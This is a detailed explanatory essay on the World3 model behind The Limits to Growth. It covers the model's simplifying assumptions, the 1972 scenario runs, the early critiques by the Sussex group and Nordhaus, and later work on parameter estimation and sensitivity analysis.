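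To model family size, the team used birth rates and incomes for the world's countries, and surveys of how many people wanted more than four children. They also drew on the economist J. J. Spengler, who argued that parents weigh the value and cost of another child against their resources. As countries industrialize, children earn less for the family and cost more to raise. The team acknowledged that the figures did not show that income itself lowers birth rates.

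The team had almost no data on how global pollution affects life expectancy, so they drew several possible curves and ran the model with each. The model's general pattern of behaviour did not change substantially, and they chose what they called a conservative guess. They argued that leaving the effect out would be a greater error than guessing its size, which is reasonable, since leaving it out amounts to assuming it is zero.

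Their test is a sensible way to decide where to look for better data. It is a weaker reason to trust the model, because changing one curve at a time cannot show what happens if several are wrong together. According to American Scientist, nobody statistically analyzed the errors in the inputs. Donella Meadows later described the parameters as a mixture of well-known constants, social statistics that were likely to change, and pure guesses that might be right only to an order of magnitude.

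Even perfect records of the world economy from 1900 to 1970 could not have been used to estimate the steep part of the resource table, which is the part that ends growth. The table is flat until only 60% of the stock remains, and about 95% remained in 1970. Evidence for the steep part would have to come from particular mines and oil fields that had already run low, and extrapolating from those to all the world's minerals together is a large step.

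### One region

World3 treats the world as a single region with one average person. Meadows and colleagues wanted to study only broad behaviour modes, and they thought the basic relations among people, food, investment and resources were the same everywhere. They also thought a simple model would be easier to understand and that others could add detail later. They said the data already implicitly included the effects of inequality.

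This holds only while inequality stays roughly the same. Suppose half the world's people have 0.5 times the subsistence amount of food and the rest have 3.5 times. The average is twice subsistence, for which the table gives a life expectancy multiplier of 1.2. Applying the table to each group separately and averaging the results gives 0.91. Average food per person can therefore be above subsistence during a famine, and if inequality grows, World3 will underestimate deaths.

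The opposite error is possible when decline begins, because all of World3 declines together, while in reality some regions might escape or help others. The team expected a food crisis to hit poor countries hardest and a resource crisis to hit rich ones, but the model cannot show this difference.

### One resource

World3 treats all fuels and minerals as one stock because, in the team's view, each follows the same general pattern at its own level and pace. This assumes that any mineral can replace any other at no cost, which is optimistic if the world runs short of something it cannot replace. It also assumes that nothing outside the stock can replace it, which is pessimistic if industry can turn to renewable energy or to very common rocks.

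*Limits To Growth*, a University of Leeds teaching page on the model, quotes the energy scholar Vaclav Smil, who objected to combining oil and phosphate rock in one total. He described oil as limited but easy to replace, and phosphate rock as immensely abundant but without a substitute. The direction of the error is hard to judge, because a shortage of oil might be less harmful than World3 implies, while including phosphate makes the supply of fuel look larger than it is.

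World3 is also too pessimistic about economies that learn to use fewer resources. In the model, the share of industrial capital needed to obtain resources depends only on the fraction that remains, regardless of how much industry extracts that year. Once only 30% was left, even a world that used very little would need half its industrial capital to obtain resources.

### One pollutant

Persistent pollution represents long-lived substances that spread around the world, such as lead, mercury, asbestos, stable pesticides and radioactive isotopes. The team chose this group because scientists were beginning to understand how such substances move through the environment. The University of Leeds counts two pollutants, and the model does include a separate effect of air pollution on crops, but this effect has no stock and starts only when industrial output passes ten times its 1970 level.

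Grouping different pollutants together makes pollution look harder to control than it may be, since a government can ban one pesticide without shrinking the rest of the economy. Leaving out the harm from global warming has the opposite effect. *The Limits to Growth* discusses the rise of carbon dioxide, but the team did not model climate specifically.

### No prices

Meadows and colleagues partly attributed the decline in the standard run to rising resource prices, but no equation in World3 contains a price. Instead, a table directly relates resource scarcity to the capital needed to obtain resources. The team had included prices in their chromium simulation, but they left such detail to smaller models of individual sectors to keep the world model simple.

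World3 has no prices, so scarcity does not encourage anyone to look for new deposits, use less or switch materials, except where the modeller has put such a response into a table. This tends to make the modelled decline too early and too steep. But real prices may stay low while a stock runs down and then jump too late for industry to adjust, or they may swing widely as investors overreact. World3 leaves out these failures too, which makes it too optimistic in that respect.

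### No war or politics

The model has no governments, armies, trade disputes or migration. The team said they left out wars and epidemics because these might end growth sooner than the model indicated. They also said they had chosen the most optimistic estimate in every doubtful case, and concluded that the model was biased towards letting growth continue too long.

That argument is persuasive for wars but less so for politics as a whole. Governments can also prevent or soften a crisis by passing pollution laws, paying for research and rationing scarce goods. World3 includes these responses only if the modeller switches them on. A run without them shows what happens if people respond only in the ways already built into the model's tables, so it can be too pessimistic. *Groping in the Dark* (Meadows, Richardson and Bruckmann, 1982) reports that the builders of several global models later agreed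 that social and political forces mattered most for the future and that their models represented these forces least well.

### A fixed capital-output ratio

In their basic account of economic growth, Meadows and colleagues assumed that capital works at constant efficiency. Resource depletion is the main factor that then changes this efficiency. With a base capital-output ratio of 3, industry needs 3.2 units of capital for each unit of output while resources are plentiful, and 10 units when 20% of resources remain.

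World3's constant ratio of capital to output leaves out diminishing returns. If each added factory contributed less than the one before, growth would slow earlier and more gradually, and the economy might be smaller when it reached a limit. The constant ratio therefore makes fast growth followed by a sharp turn more likely.

It also leaves out rising productivity. Suppose engineers reduce the capital needed per unit of output by 1% a year. After 50 years, the capital-output ratio in the illustrative economy has fallen from 3 to about 1.8, and capital can keep growing until 28% of the resource remains instead of 38%. The extra output also uses up the resource faster, which reduces the time gained.

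### No continuing technical progress

World3 has no single variable for technology. The team argued that such a variable would be meaningless because birth control pills, high-yield grain and offshore drilling affect different parts of the world in different ways. To represent a new technology, they had to change the relation it affected in the model.

In the equations, 16 quantities have one value or table before a chosen policy year and another after it. They include the lifetime of capital, the resources needed per unit of use and the pollution from industry and farms. To represent recycling, for example, the modeller sets a lower value for resource use that takes effect all at once in 1975 and lasts for the rest of the run.

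The model's tables already include some past progress, such as better medicine and the higher yields from modern farm inputs. But unless the modeller changes the model, nothing becomes more efficient as people learn, and scarcity does not speed up invention. This makes the 1972 model too pessimistic if improvement continues for a century. The model can also be too optimistic, because a technology that the modeller switches on works immediately and everywhere, and costs nothing unless the modeller adds a cost. The team later added technologies that respond gradually to shortages and pollution.

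## What the 1972 runs showed and what was claimed for them

*The Limits to Growth* presents twelve runs of World3. One continues past trends, six add resources or better technology, and five restrict growth. Meadows and colleagues left the vertical scales off the graphs and kept the time axis vague so that readers would look at the shapes of the curves. In *The Limits to Growth model*, Herrington (2022) compared four later versions of these runs with data.

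### More resources and better technology

The standard run assumes no great change in people's values or in the way the world economy has worked since 1900. Industry declines first, as resources are depleted. Population grows for some years longer, then falls as food and medical care run short. In the 1974 technical report's version of this run, according to the online encyclopedia EncycloReader, industrial output and food per person peak in 2015, population peaks at seven billion in 2030, and pollution peaks in 2035 at 11 times its 1970 level.

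The team doubled their estimate of the world's resources in case it was too low. They then added four technologies, all starting in 1975. Recycling, which they thought cheap nuclear power might make possible, cuts the new resources needed per unit of industrial output to a quarter. Pollution control cuts pollution per unit of output to a quarter. Better farming doubles the yield per hectare. Perfect birth control prevents all unwanted births, but parents still have as many children as they want.

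| Assumptions | What ends growth | Course of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run | Resource depletion | Output per person peaks around 2015, population around 2030 |
| Double resources | Pollution | Industry grows larger than in the standard run but still depletes most of the resources |
| Double resources, recycling | Pollution | Population peaks at about the same level as without recycling, then falls faster and further |
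| Double resources, recycling, pollution control | Lack of farmland | Population and output per person rise well above their peaks without pollution control |
| Double resources, recycling, pollution control, higher yields | Pollution | Output per person briefly approaches the American level of 1970 |
| Double resources, recycling, pollution control, birth control | Lack of food | The food crisis comes about 20 years later than without birth control |
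| Double resources and all four technologies | Erosion, depletion and pollution together | Population stays constant for a time, then deaths rise |

The team put no years on the later peaks, but growth ends before 2100 in every run.

### Why one limit leads to another

The sequence is an argument that removing one limit lets growth continue until it reaches another. Simple arithmetic shows why this can happen. If use grows by 4% a year, a resource that would last 250 years at constant use lasts only about 60. Doubling the resource makes it last 76 years. But industry nearly doubles in those extra 16 years, and so does its pollution unless technology becomes cleaner.

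Pollution control helps only for a while. If pollution per unit of output is cut to a quarter but output grows by 4% a year, total pollution returns to its original level in about 35 years. The run with higher yields follows this pattern: industrial output soon quadruples, and pollution returns.

The argument is sound for improvements that happen once. But if pollution per unit of output fell by 4% every year, the decline would offset 4% growth for as long as it continued, and none of the twelve runs tests this. The team had a reason to doubt that such progress could continue. At one beet sugar plant, removing the first 30% of the organic waste cost less than $1 a pound. Beyond 65%, each further pound cost more than $20, and at 95% it cost $60. These figures show that the last part of a clean-up is the most expensive, but they come from a single date, so they can't show how much cheaper the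 equipment might become.

### Restricting growth

The team next set births equal to deaths from 1975. Population stayed constant and income per person rose very quickly, until resource depletion made industry collapse. When they also stopped capital growth in 1985, by setting investment equal to depreciation, the sudden collapse no longer occurred, but output still declined later as resources ran short.

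To get a lasting stable state, *The Limits to Growth* had to combine restricted growth with new technology and different priorities. In that run, population stopped growing in 1975 and capital in 1990. Resource use and pollution per unit of output fell by three-quarters. Consumers shifted from goods to services, society gave priority to food production and soil conservation, and capital lasted longer.

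The world population in this run was only slightly larger than in the early 1970s, and people lived nearly 70 years on average. They had more than twice as much food as in 1970. Their average income was $1,800, about half the American level at the time and three times the world average. Resources still ran down, but slowly enough for industry to adjust.

The team also ran a less strict version, because no government could make births equal deaths overnight. In this run, everyone had perfect birth control and wanted two children on average, and industrial output per person stayed near its 1975 level. The larger population left people poorer than in the stricter run, though still better off than the world average in the early 1970s.

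When the same policies began in 2000 instead of 1975, food and resource shortages appeared before 2100. During the 25-year delay, the simulated world used about as many resources as it did from 1975 to 2100 in the run without the delay.

These runs are reasonable evidence that stopping growth helps, but they don't isolate the effect of stopping it. Soil erosion helped to end growth in the run with all four technologies, yet only the stabilised runs included soil conservation and longer-lasting capital. A fairer comparison would have added both to a run in which growth continued. Pollution might well have ended growth in such a run anyway, but the team did not publish one.

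### Dates, behaviour modes and policy

People have read the runs as a forecast of when events would happen, as a claim about the general pattern of the world's behaviour over time, and as proof that governments must limit growth. The evidence is better for some of these claims than for others.

Meadows and colleagues wrote of the standard run that "the exact timing of these events is not meaningful", and that none of the computer outputs was a prediction. But they also said "with some confidence" that, without major changes in the present system, growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest".

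The two statements are consistent, because someone can be unsure whether growth will end in 2015 or 2050 and still be confident that it will end by 2072. The team also thought their model was biased towards continued growth.

But "certainly" was too strong. At 4% growth in use, the 250-year resource would have to be more than five times as large to last a century. At 2% growth, it would last 90 years, and a stock about 30% larger would last the century. For resources, an unplanned slowdown could therefore delay the end of growth past the team's deadline. Some of World3's omissions, such as continuing technical progress, also make it too pessimistic.

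The team's claim about how the world system behaves is harder to reconcile with the disclaimers. They concluded that its basic behaviour mode was exponential growth followed by collapse, with or without new technology, and called "a rather sudden and uncontrollable decline" the most probable result of present trends. But they wrote that each run was valid only until growth ends and collapse begins, because people would behave differently once population and income were falling.

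A model that is valid only until the peak can support the claim that growth will end, but not the claim that the decline will be sudden. The team could reply that lost resources and worn-out capital would force some decline whatever people did, but the speed of that decline would still depend on how people responded. Elsewhere in the book, the team accepted that a collapse might be gradual or strike different regions at different times. Critics soon began to test whether small changes in the model's numbers would prevent the collapse.

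The policy claim needs the most support. The team found no set of policies that avoided collapse while population and capital grew freely, and concluded that society should limit growth deliberately. They also called technologies such as recycling, pollution control and contraceptives vital, provided that society restrained growth as well. But the six published runs with extra resources or technology cover only a few of the possible policies. Growth may also slow without deliberate limits, as population growth partly does in World3 when rising income reduces family size.

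Choosing a policy also requires judging which outcome is better, and the team acknowledged that their own values shaped that judgement. They wanted a world that could last without a sudden collapse and meet everyone's basic material needs.

### The table of mineral reserves

A table of 19 resources in *The Limits to Growth* led many people to believe, wrongly, that the book predicted the world would run out of oil, gold and other minerals by 2000. The table is separate from the World3 runs and appears in an earlier chapter.

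The table starts from known reserves, which are deposits that people have already found and can mine economically. Dividing these by yearly use gives s, the number of years they would last at constant use. If use grows at a rate r, they last for a shorter time:

years = ln(1 + r × s) / r

Known oil reserves were enough for 31 years at constant use, but use was growing by 3.9% a year. At that growth rate, they would last ln(1 + 0.039 × 31) / 0.039, or about 20 years. The team then repeated the calculation with five times the known reserves.

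| Resource | Years at constant use | Years at growing use | Years at growing use, five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 9 | 29 |
| Tin | 17 | 15 | 61 |
| Oil | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| Copper | 36 | 21 | 48 |
| Aluminium | 100 | 31 | 55 |
| Iron | 240 | 93 | 173 |
| Coal | 2,300 | 111 | 150 |

Counting from 1970, known reserves of ten of the 19 resources would run out before 2000 if use kept growing. This calculation assumes that nobody finds new reserves and that rising prices do not reduce demand. With five times the reserves, only gold would run out before 2000.

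Meadows and colleagues explained that actual supplies would depend on much more complicated factors, such as those in their chromium simulation. They forecast that most important minerals would be extremely costly in 100 years if demand kept growing exponentially. World3's 250-year stock is far larger than most of the table's reserves, and industry is still growing in 2000 in the standard run.

The team did make it easy, though, for a reader who skipped the qualifications to take the table for a forecast. They described the figures that assumed growing use as the "probable lifetime" of each resource if that growth continued, and wrote that copper "would actually last only 21 years at the present rate of growth". They also quoted a 1970 report by the US Council on Environmental Quality, which warned that silver, tin and uranium might be in short supply by the end of the century.

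### Values in the choice of runs

*The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026), a political science preprint, argues that the choice of runs is itself normative. In its account, the runs compare policies by whether they avoid collapse, and only coordinated worldwide stabilisation of population, capital and pollution does so. World3 does not represent owners or rival powers, so it treats ecological limits as a management problem that everyone shares.

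The April revision of *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* adds that in this scheme capitalist and socialist growth both lead to collapse, but the consequences for the two systems are unequal. It does not suggest that the team intended this.

The Club of Rome's own commentary at the end of the 1972 book supports the point about omissions. The Club's executive committee wanted rich countries to slow their growth while helping poor countries to grow faster, and warned that freezing existing inequalities would look like neocolonialism. World3 has only one region, so it cannot simulate the policy its sponsors recommended. The committee also accepted the objection, made by the chairman of a 1971 meeting in Moscow, that "man is no mere biocybernetic device".

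In the team's defence, nobody can publish every possible run, and they tested technology, the most popular remedy, before they restricted growth. They stated their values openly and later published the equations, so anyone who preferred other policies could test those policies. Outside the model, they also argued that growth was widening the gap between rich and poor, and that without growth, societies could no longer postpone deciding how to share wealth.

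Leaving out ownership matters little when calculating how long a stock will last at a given rate of use, since the arithmetic is the same under any economic system. It matters much more when deciding who should stop growing and how much they should give up.

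## The first critics and the modellers' replies, 1972 to 1975

When *The Limits to Growth* appeared in March 1972, reviewers had no equations to check. As Hecox recounts, a public relations firm had prepared the launch, but the technical report on World3 took more than two and a half years to reach the public. A few groups obtained drafts, but everyone else had only World2, whose equations Forrester had published in 1971. A team at the University of Sussex read the drafts and examined both models, while the Yale economist William Nordhaus concentrated on World2.

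### The Sussex review

In *Thinking about the future*, Cole, Freeman and colleagues (1973) divided the model among specialists. R. W. Page took resources and population, Pauline Marstrand and K. L. R. Pavitt took agriculture, P. A. Julien and Christopher Freeman took industry, and Marstrand and T. C. Sinclair took pollution. The American edition was titled *Models of Doom*. According to *Critical approaches to innovation and alternative policy models for innovation* (2025), it helped give the MIT team a reputation as doomsayers. But Freeman also called the world models, in the book, among the most original and ambitious constructions in the history of social science.

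Sam Cole, a mathematical physicist, examined the data behind the models. *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, by the blogger eoinaldo, quotes his conclusion that the only real data Forrester appeared to have used in World2 were the world's population in 1900 and 1970. World3 had three times as many equations, but Cole thought its data were no better. He also objected that the team had compared countries at a single date and used the result to describe change over time, for example in the curve for resource use.

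Marstrand and Sinclair concluded that the pollution sector added nothing to the understanding of pollution. They complained that adding all pollutants together distracted people from "urgent, and still soluble problems" in particular places. Other critics asked why pollution control in the model could cut pollution per unit of output to a quarter but no further. They expected filthy air or water to cause local political pressure long before the whole planet was in danger, and richer people to demand a cleaner environment.

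That is a good argument about smoke and sewage, which people can see and smell, but a weaker one about the long-lived substances that World3's pollution stock represents. These can keep building up in animals after their use falls, as in the team's DDT simulation, so political pressure that started with visible damage would come late.

Marie Jahoda, a social psychologist, made the point more generally in the book's closing chapter. She argued that people change their social arrangements when conditions become intolerable, and that history has many sudden turns of this kind but no sudden break in the physical world. Hecox agreed that World3 contained no such adaptation, but he noted that the critics had not explained why they ignored the time societies take to recognise a problem. This delay was central to the team's case, and it can make even inventive adaptation start too late.

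### Steady technical progress

The Sussex group disagreed with the modellers mainly about technology. They held that enough technical and social progress could overcome natural limits, or at least keep postponing them. The 1972 runs could not test this because they included only one-off improvements.

An example shows how much steady progress would change resource depletion. Suppose a resource would last 250 years at constant use, the economy grows by 4% a year, and the amount of the resource needed per unit of output falls by a fixed percentage every year.

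| Yearly fall in resource needed per unit of output | How long the resource lasts |
|---|---|
| None | 60 years |
| 2% | 90 years |
| 3% | 125 years |
| 4% | 250 years |
| 4.4% or more | Forever |

The last row is possible even with a finite stock. If total use shrinks by 0.4% a year, all future use adds up to 250 times the first year's use, which is exactly the size of the stock. The same reasoning applies to pollution per unit of output. The outcome depends on whether technology improves faster than the economy grows, and a small difference between the two rates determines whether there is a crisis within a few generations or none at all.

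This supports the Sussex group's view that the collapse depends on leaving out steady progress, but it also shows how much progress their view requires. If the resource used per unit of output fell by 4.4% a year for a century, it would end at about an eightieth of its original level. That might be possible for services, but it is hard to imagine for bridges or fertilizer. Slower economic growth lowers the requirement, and an economy growing at 1% a year needs a yearly saving of only 1.4%.

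### Running the model backwards

Cole and the mathematician Robert Curnow tested whether the models could reproduce the past. They ran World2 backwards from its starting date and got unrealistic results. According to eoinaldo, they also reported that a run starting in 1850 instead of 1900 collapsed in 1970. They then published an article on both models in *Nature*.

Failing the backward run is weaker evidence against a model than it may seem, because even a perfect model of pollution would fail without perfect data. When a model runs forwards, a balancing loop shrinks errors. If nature removes pollution in one year on average, most of an error in the starting amount disappears within two or three years. In reverse, the same loop magnifies errors by a factor of 2.7 a year, or about 22,000 in ten years, so an error of 0.1% in the 1970 figure becomes an error of 2,200% for 1960.

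Starting earlier and running forwards is fairer, but the result depends on the starting values. Without a policy change, calendar dates make no difference to World2's results. Entering the figures for 1900 and labelling them 1850 would shift the whole run fifty years earlier, so that population stopped growing by 1970 instead of 2020. A useful test would start from the real population and capital of 1850. If the model still collapsed by 1970, it would have overstated growth in the nineteenth century, which would be a reason to distrust its growth rates in the twenty-first.

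### The team's answer and the charge of pessimism

The American edition of the Sussex book included a reply from the Meadows team, and American Scientist notes that the team stood by their model. They traced much of the disagreement to whether people are seen as uniquely able to overcome natural constraints or as one species among many that depend on natural systems. They saw no objective way to choose between these views.

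That is a fair description of the people involved, but part of their dispute was factual. Both sides could look up how fast industry reduces its use of copper or its output of lead, whatever their view of humanity. The team had given a more specific answer in 1972, when they called technological optimism the most common and most dangerous reaction to their findings. They said that technology relieves the symptoms of growth without removing the cause. This holds if technology improves more slowly than the economy grows, but if it improves as fast, the symptoms may disappear.

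Cole and Curnow also charged that pessimistic assumptions had produced the pessimistic results. Freeman made the same charge in his chapter title, "Malthus with a Computer", which refers to Thomas Malthus, who argued around 1800 that population tends to outgrow its food supply. But every model's results follow from its assumptions, and a century of steady progress is also an assumption. The charge is convincing only where the critics could show that a particular assumption was less likely than its alternative. They came closest to doing so for technology, because the standard run was supposed to continue past trends, which included continual improvement.

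### Nordhaus on World2

In "World Dynamics: Measurement without Data" (*Economic Journal*, December 1973), Nordhaus wrote that World2 linked 43 variables through 22 nonlinear relationships, and that Forrester had drawn none of them from data or empirical studies. Nordhaus said in an interview for Oltmans's *On Growth* (1974) that until somebody checked the model against evidence, it could just as well describe an ant colony.

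Ugo Bardi, a chemist who defends *The Limits to Growth*, answers him in Resilience's *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (2018). Bardi says that Forrester and the Meadows team did calibrate their models to historical data, though they left the data off their graphs. He adds that Newton, too, proposed a plausible law of gravitation and then checked it against the planets, rather than deriving it by fitting curves.

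The comparison with Newton's law is a weak defence of World2. Newton's law has one constant and correctly gives the orbits of many bodies. World2 has dozens of numbers, and by Cole's count Forrester used two real figures to set them. Nordhaus's title is therefore nearly accurate for World2. It would have been unfair to World3, whose builders used data on steel consumption and birth rates. Nordhaus (1992) acknowledged that they had made some attempt at calibration.

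One of Nordhaus's technical complaints rests on a misreading. He wrote that if the world doubled both its blast furnaces and its ore fields, World2's output of pig iron would quadruple. The relevant equation multiplies capital by a factor that depends on the resource remaining. With half the resource left, 100 units of capital count as 50. If both the capital and the resource double, 200 units count as 200, which is four times as much. Bardi replies that the other equations correct this, but they can't change what a given amount of capital produces at that moment. A better reply is that the factor depends on the *fraction* of the original resource that remains, which represents the quality of the ore. Two identical worlds together would have twice the furnaces and ore fields of one, but the same fraction left, so they would make twice as much iron.

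In the interview, Nordhaus named three larger faults in World2: the wrong relation between income and population, no technical progress, and no prices or politics through which people could adapt. He cited studies by the economists John Kendrick and Edward Denison, who found that output per unit of input had risen by 1.5% to 3% a year for a century. After another century at those rates, the same inputs would produce 4 to 19 times as much output. But the inputs in such studies are mostly labour and capital, so the figures don't measure how fast industry was learning to use less ore.

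He argued that scarcity would in reality make materials more expensive and lead industry to switch to more plentiful ones. He accepted that prices fail to protect air and water, which nobody owns, and thought governments would have to protect them.

Nordhaus ran a simplified version of the model with a constant or slowly shrinking population, and found that people became richer than ever before. World3's run with births equal to deaths had also begun with a boom, but it ended in resource depletion. Lasting affluence in World3 therefore requires not only a constant population but also technical progress or substitution, the subjects of Nordhaus's other two objections.

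### Income and population growth

Nordhaus's best-known evidence was a chart on which he plotted population data for several countries against their income, alongside a curve he labelled as Forrester's assumption. Population growth was slower in the richer countries, but on Forrester's curve it rose with consumption.

In *The debate on World dynamics*, Forrester, Low and Mass (1974) replied that Nordhaus's curve was not comparable with his data. The curve showed how living standards affected the birth rate in World2 when food, crowding and pollution stayed constant, but in the data all four varied at once. When they ran the complete model, its birth rate fell as income rose, much as in the historical record. They concluded that Nordhaus's data supported the model.

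World2's own tables show the difference. Under normal conditions the model has 40 births and 28 deaths a year per 1,000 people.

| Conditions compared with normal | Births per 1,000 | Deaths per 1,000 | Population growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything normal | 40 | 28 | 1.2% |
| Living standards doubled | 34 | 20 | 1.4% |
| Living standards and crowding doubled | 31 | 24 | 0.7% |
| Living standards and food doubled | 54 | 10 | 4.5% |

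Doubling living standards alone speeds up population growth from 1.2% to 1.4%, the effect Nordhaus drew. If crowding doubles as well, growth slows to 0.7%. With both rising, data on income and population alone would show growth slowing as people became richer, even though higher living standards speed it up in the model. Forrester and his colleagues were right that the chart could not refute World2.

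They were wrong that the data supported it. Rich countries differ from poor ones mainly in having more goods and more food, and the last row of the table shows World2's result for that combination. The United States in 1970 had about 18 births and 9.5 deaths per 1,000 people, and its population density was a little below the world average. If Americans had at least four times normal living standards and one and a half times normal food, World2's tables give about 8 deaths per 1,000, close to the true figure, but 36 births, twice the true figure.

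In World2, pollution would have to be more than 25 times the world's 1970 level to halve American births, and that much pollution would nearly triple deaths. Extreme crowding would also reduce births but raise deaths. The model can slow population growth by making life worse, but it cannot produce the combination of few births and few deaths found in every rich country.

Forrester's group accepted country data as support for World2, so they can hardly reject it as evidence against the model, even if Forrester built World2 for the whole planet and never meant anyone to apply it to one country. Nordhaus used a poor test to reach a correct conclusion about World2. He was wrong to extend that conclusion to World3, where industrial growth lowers the number of children that parents want.

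The causes of lower births matter for policy as well as for accuracy. If crowding and pollution hold births down, economic growth leads to trouble before population stops growing, but if prosperity does, growth in poor countries is part of the remedy. Robert Solow, an economist at MIT, made the same objection to World2's population assumption in 1973, as eoinaldo recounts.

Few economists read the reply, because it appeared in *Policy Sciences* and not in the *Economic Journal*. Bardi thinks the *Economic Journal* probably refused it, but he has no record that Forrester submitted it there. Forrester told Oltmans that he felt much as the psychologist B. F. Skinner did about reviewers. Skinner thought most of his had misunderstood him or avoided the issues. Myrtveit re-examined the dispute in *The World Model Controversy* (2005) and found that the two sides disagreed about principles and values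 as well as facts and theories.

### A guide for policy

In *World Dynamics*, Forrester had written that he trusted his model more than any other he had, and that he should therefore use it to recommend action. But the best available model may not be good enough to act on. A rough model may reasonably guide the choice of a general direction, but not a decision where a small error would be dangerous.

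Wendy Allen wrote *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World* (1975) for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. She examined what Forrester and Meadows counted as a valid model and what they thought exact numbers contributed to its accuracy. She also described two modified versions of the world model and the standards their makers had used to judge the original. She concluded that Forrester and Meadows had overstated the original model's value as a policy tool, and that such models needed much more scientific work before policymakers could rely on them.

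Her verdict is more moderate than Nordhaus's and easier to defend. She accepts using a world model to find questions, such as whether saving resources would worsen pollution, but not to decide how far investment should fall. Meanwhile, other researchers had begun to measure how much the results changed when they altered the numbers.

### Can statistics find the parameters?

Economists would normally have estimated the model's parameters by regression, which finds the values that make an equation fit recorded data most closely. Forrester's followers mostly declined to do this. Graham (1976), in *Parameter Formulation and Estimation in System Dynamics Model*, explained that each parameter in a well-made model corresponds to a real process, so a modeller can set it by describing that process. For instance, an engineer can estimate the lifetime of a factory without any time series.

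In *On the Applicability of Econometric Methods to System Dynamics Models* (1984), Sommer pointed out that the reverse is true for whole economies, where official statistics contain plenty of data on variables, such as output and population, but almost none on parameters. He also noted that Forrester, who in 1961 had thought statistical tests acceptable but mostly useless, considered them dangerous by the 1980s.

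Peter Senge, a student of system dynamics at MIT, supplied the reason in experiments that began in 1974. He used one of Forrester's company models, in which sales depend on the number of salespeople and on how long customers wait for delivery. He generated artificial data from the model, added errors like those in real measurements, and used regression to estimate the parameters, so he could compare the estimates with the true values he had chosen. Regression worked well on data without measurement error, but when the data contained such errors the estimates were often wrong, and the usual statistical checks did not reliably detect the problem.

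In the version with a straight-line relation, each salesperson sells 475 units a month, minus 61.5 for every month that customers expect to wait. When Nathaniel Mass and Senge estimated these numbers from the artificial data, they got 408 and 27. At a four-month wait, the true equation gives sales of 229 units and theirs gives 301. Their test of statistical significance also suggested that waiting times hardly mattered, although they limit the company's growth in the model.

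Sommer repeated the exercise and traced much of the error to how the MIT group had set it up. The group had estimated a single equation for the net change in the company's order backlog, which is orders received minus orders delivered. Each of those flows follows its own rule, and when Sommer estimated them separately, he got 463 and 55, which gives 245 units at a four-month wait. He also fixed the salary and the sales budget per unit at their true values, since a company would already know them. He then estimated that the company took 25 months to adjust its sales force, against a true 20. Ordinary regression without those values fixed gave more than 400 months.

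Delays were harder. The company in the model takes four months to recognise a change in its delivery times, and regression put this at 9.3 months. Sommer showed why. In the equation for a delay, errors in measuring the gap between the true and perceived values shrink the estimated response:

estimated 1/τ = (true 1/τ) / (1 + variance of the errors / variance of the true gap)

Here τ is the delay. The variance of the errors was 0.475 and that of the true gap was 0.351, so the estimate of 1/τ falls from 0.25 to about 0.106, which implies a delay of 9.4 months instead of 4. The errors in each series were only about 10%, but the gap is a small difference between two large numbers, so the errors in it varied more than the gap itself. Sommer doubted that real economic statistics are that bad, but this is less reassuring for a world model, because nobody measured global pollution in 1900.

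In *Statistical Tools for System Dynamics*, David Peterson (1976) described a more powerful method that works with incomplete and noisy data, even when most of a model's variables are unmeasured. The method runs the model forward one step, compares the result with the available measurements, and corrects the model's stocks by an amount that depends on how reliable each measurement is. It then searches for the parameters that make the remaining errors most likely. Sommer judged that Peterson had shown this method avoids all the pitfalls in Senge's experiments.

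So regression can fail on feedback models, but the failures are a reason to use better statistics, not to abandon statistics. Sterman later called it "sloppy and lazy" to ignore numerical data or appropriate statistical tools, in a passage that Resilience quotes. The successes are also limited, because Sommer knew the equations that had generated his data, whereas the structure of the world economy is in dispute. Better statistics also cannot supply the steep part of World3's resource table, because past records do not cover it.

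Practice has since moved towards the critics. Peterson and Müller (2026), in *A Technique for Estimating the Progress of System Dynamics*, write that modellers now often calibrate to historical data and publish predictions with confidence bounds. They also explain why Forrester's attitude made sense to him. A servomechanism corrects itself as it goes, so it needs little data about the system it controls. In their simulation of a company whose salespeople suddenly become half as effective, a controller set for only half that drop earned more than twice as much as a well-tuned servomechanism. It could tolerate the mistake because it received new figures every month. A world model run from 1970 to 2100 receives no new figures, so an error in its numbers stays in the result.

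## How far small parameter changes alter the result

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs change. The Meadows team varied parameters by hand, looked at the graphs, and reported that even rather large changes generally left the model's overall pattern of behaviour the same. However, in *Parameter sensitivity of the Limits to Growth world model*, Vermeulen and De Jongh (1976) found that changing three parameters by 10% each prevented the population collapse.

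### One parameter at a time

Local sensitivity analysis changes one parameter by a small percentage, runs the model again and compares the results:

sensitivity = percentage change in output / percentage change in parameter

If making capital last 10% longer raises the 2050 population by 5%, the sensitivity is 0.5. Changing one parameter at a time takes little computation, since a model with 400 inputs needs only 401 runs. But the results hold only near the original values, and Prieur (2023) considers the method ill suited to highly nonlinear models. It also can't show what happens when several parameters change together.

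World3's equation for industrial capital shows why that matters. In the standard run, industry needs 3 units of capital for each unit of yearly output, capital lasts 14 years, and consumption takes 43% of output. Suppose agriculture and services take another 20%, which leaves 37% for reinvestment, and 5% of capital goes to obtaining resources. Capital then grows by:

0.37 × 0.95 / 3 − 1 / 14 = 0.117 − 0.071 = 4.6% a year

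The growth rate is a small difference between two larger numbers, so modest changes in either one have a large effect on it.

| Change | Yearly growth of capital |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Capital-output ratio +10% | 3.5% |
| Lifetime of capital −10% | 3.8% |
| Consumption share +10% (from 43% to 47.3%) | 3.2% |
| All three of these changes | 1.5% |
| All three in the opposite direction | 8.0% |

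The world's population was growing by about 2% a year in the early 1970s. Capital still grows faster than population after any one of the three changes, but after all three it grows more slowly, so output per person falls instead of rising. Testing each parameter separately would show only three moderate slowdowns in capital growth.

### The 1976 result

Vermeulen and De Jongh changed these three capital parameters after a local analysis showed that World3 was most sensitive to about nine parameters, according to *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model* (Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros, 2019). The others included normal life expectancy, the length of the reproductive years, desired family size, and three numbers that govern crop yields and harvests. Vermeulen and De Jongh changed several parameters at once, by 10% each, from 1975.

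They tried the capital changes in both directions. They also combined slower capital growth with more births, and faster capital growth with fewer. To raise births, they increased desired family size and shortened the reproductive years. Shortening those years raises the birth rate in World3 because women have the same number of children in less time.

The capital parameters matter so much because the standard run ends in depletion, and capital determines how fast the world depletes its resources. When Meadows and colleagues held population constant from 1975, growth in capital was enough to make industry decline.

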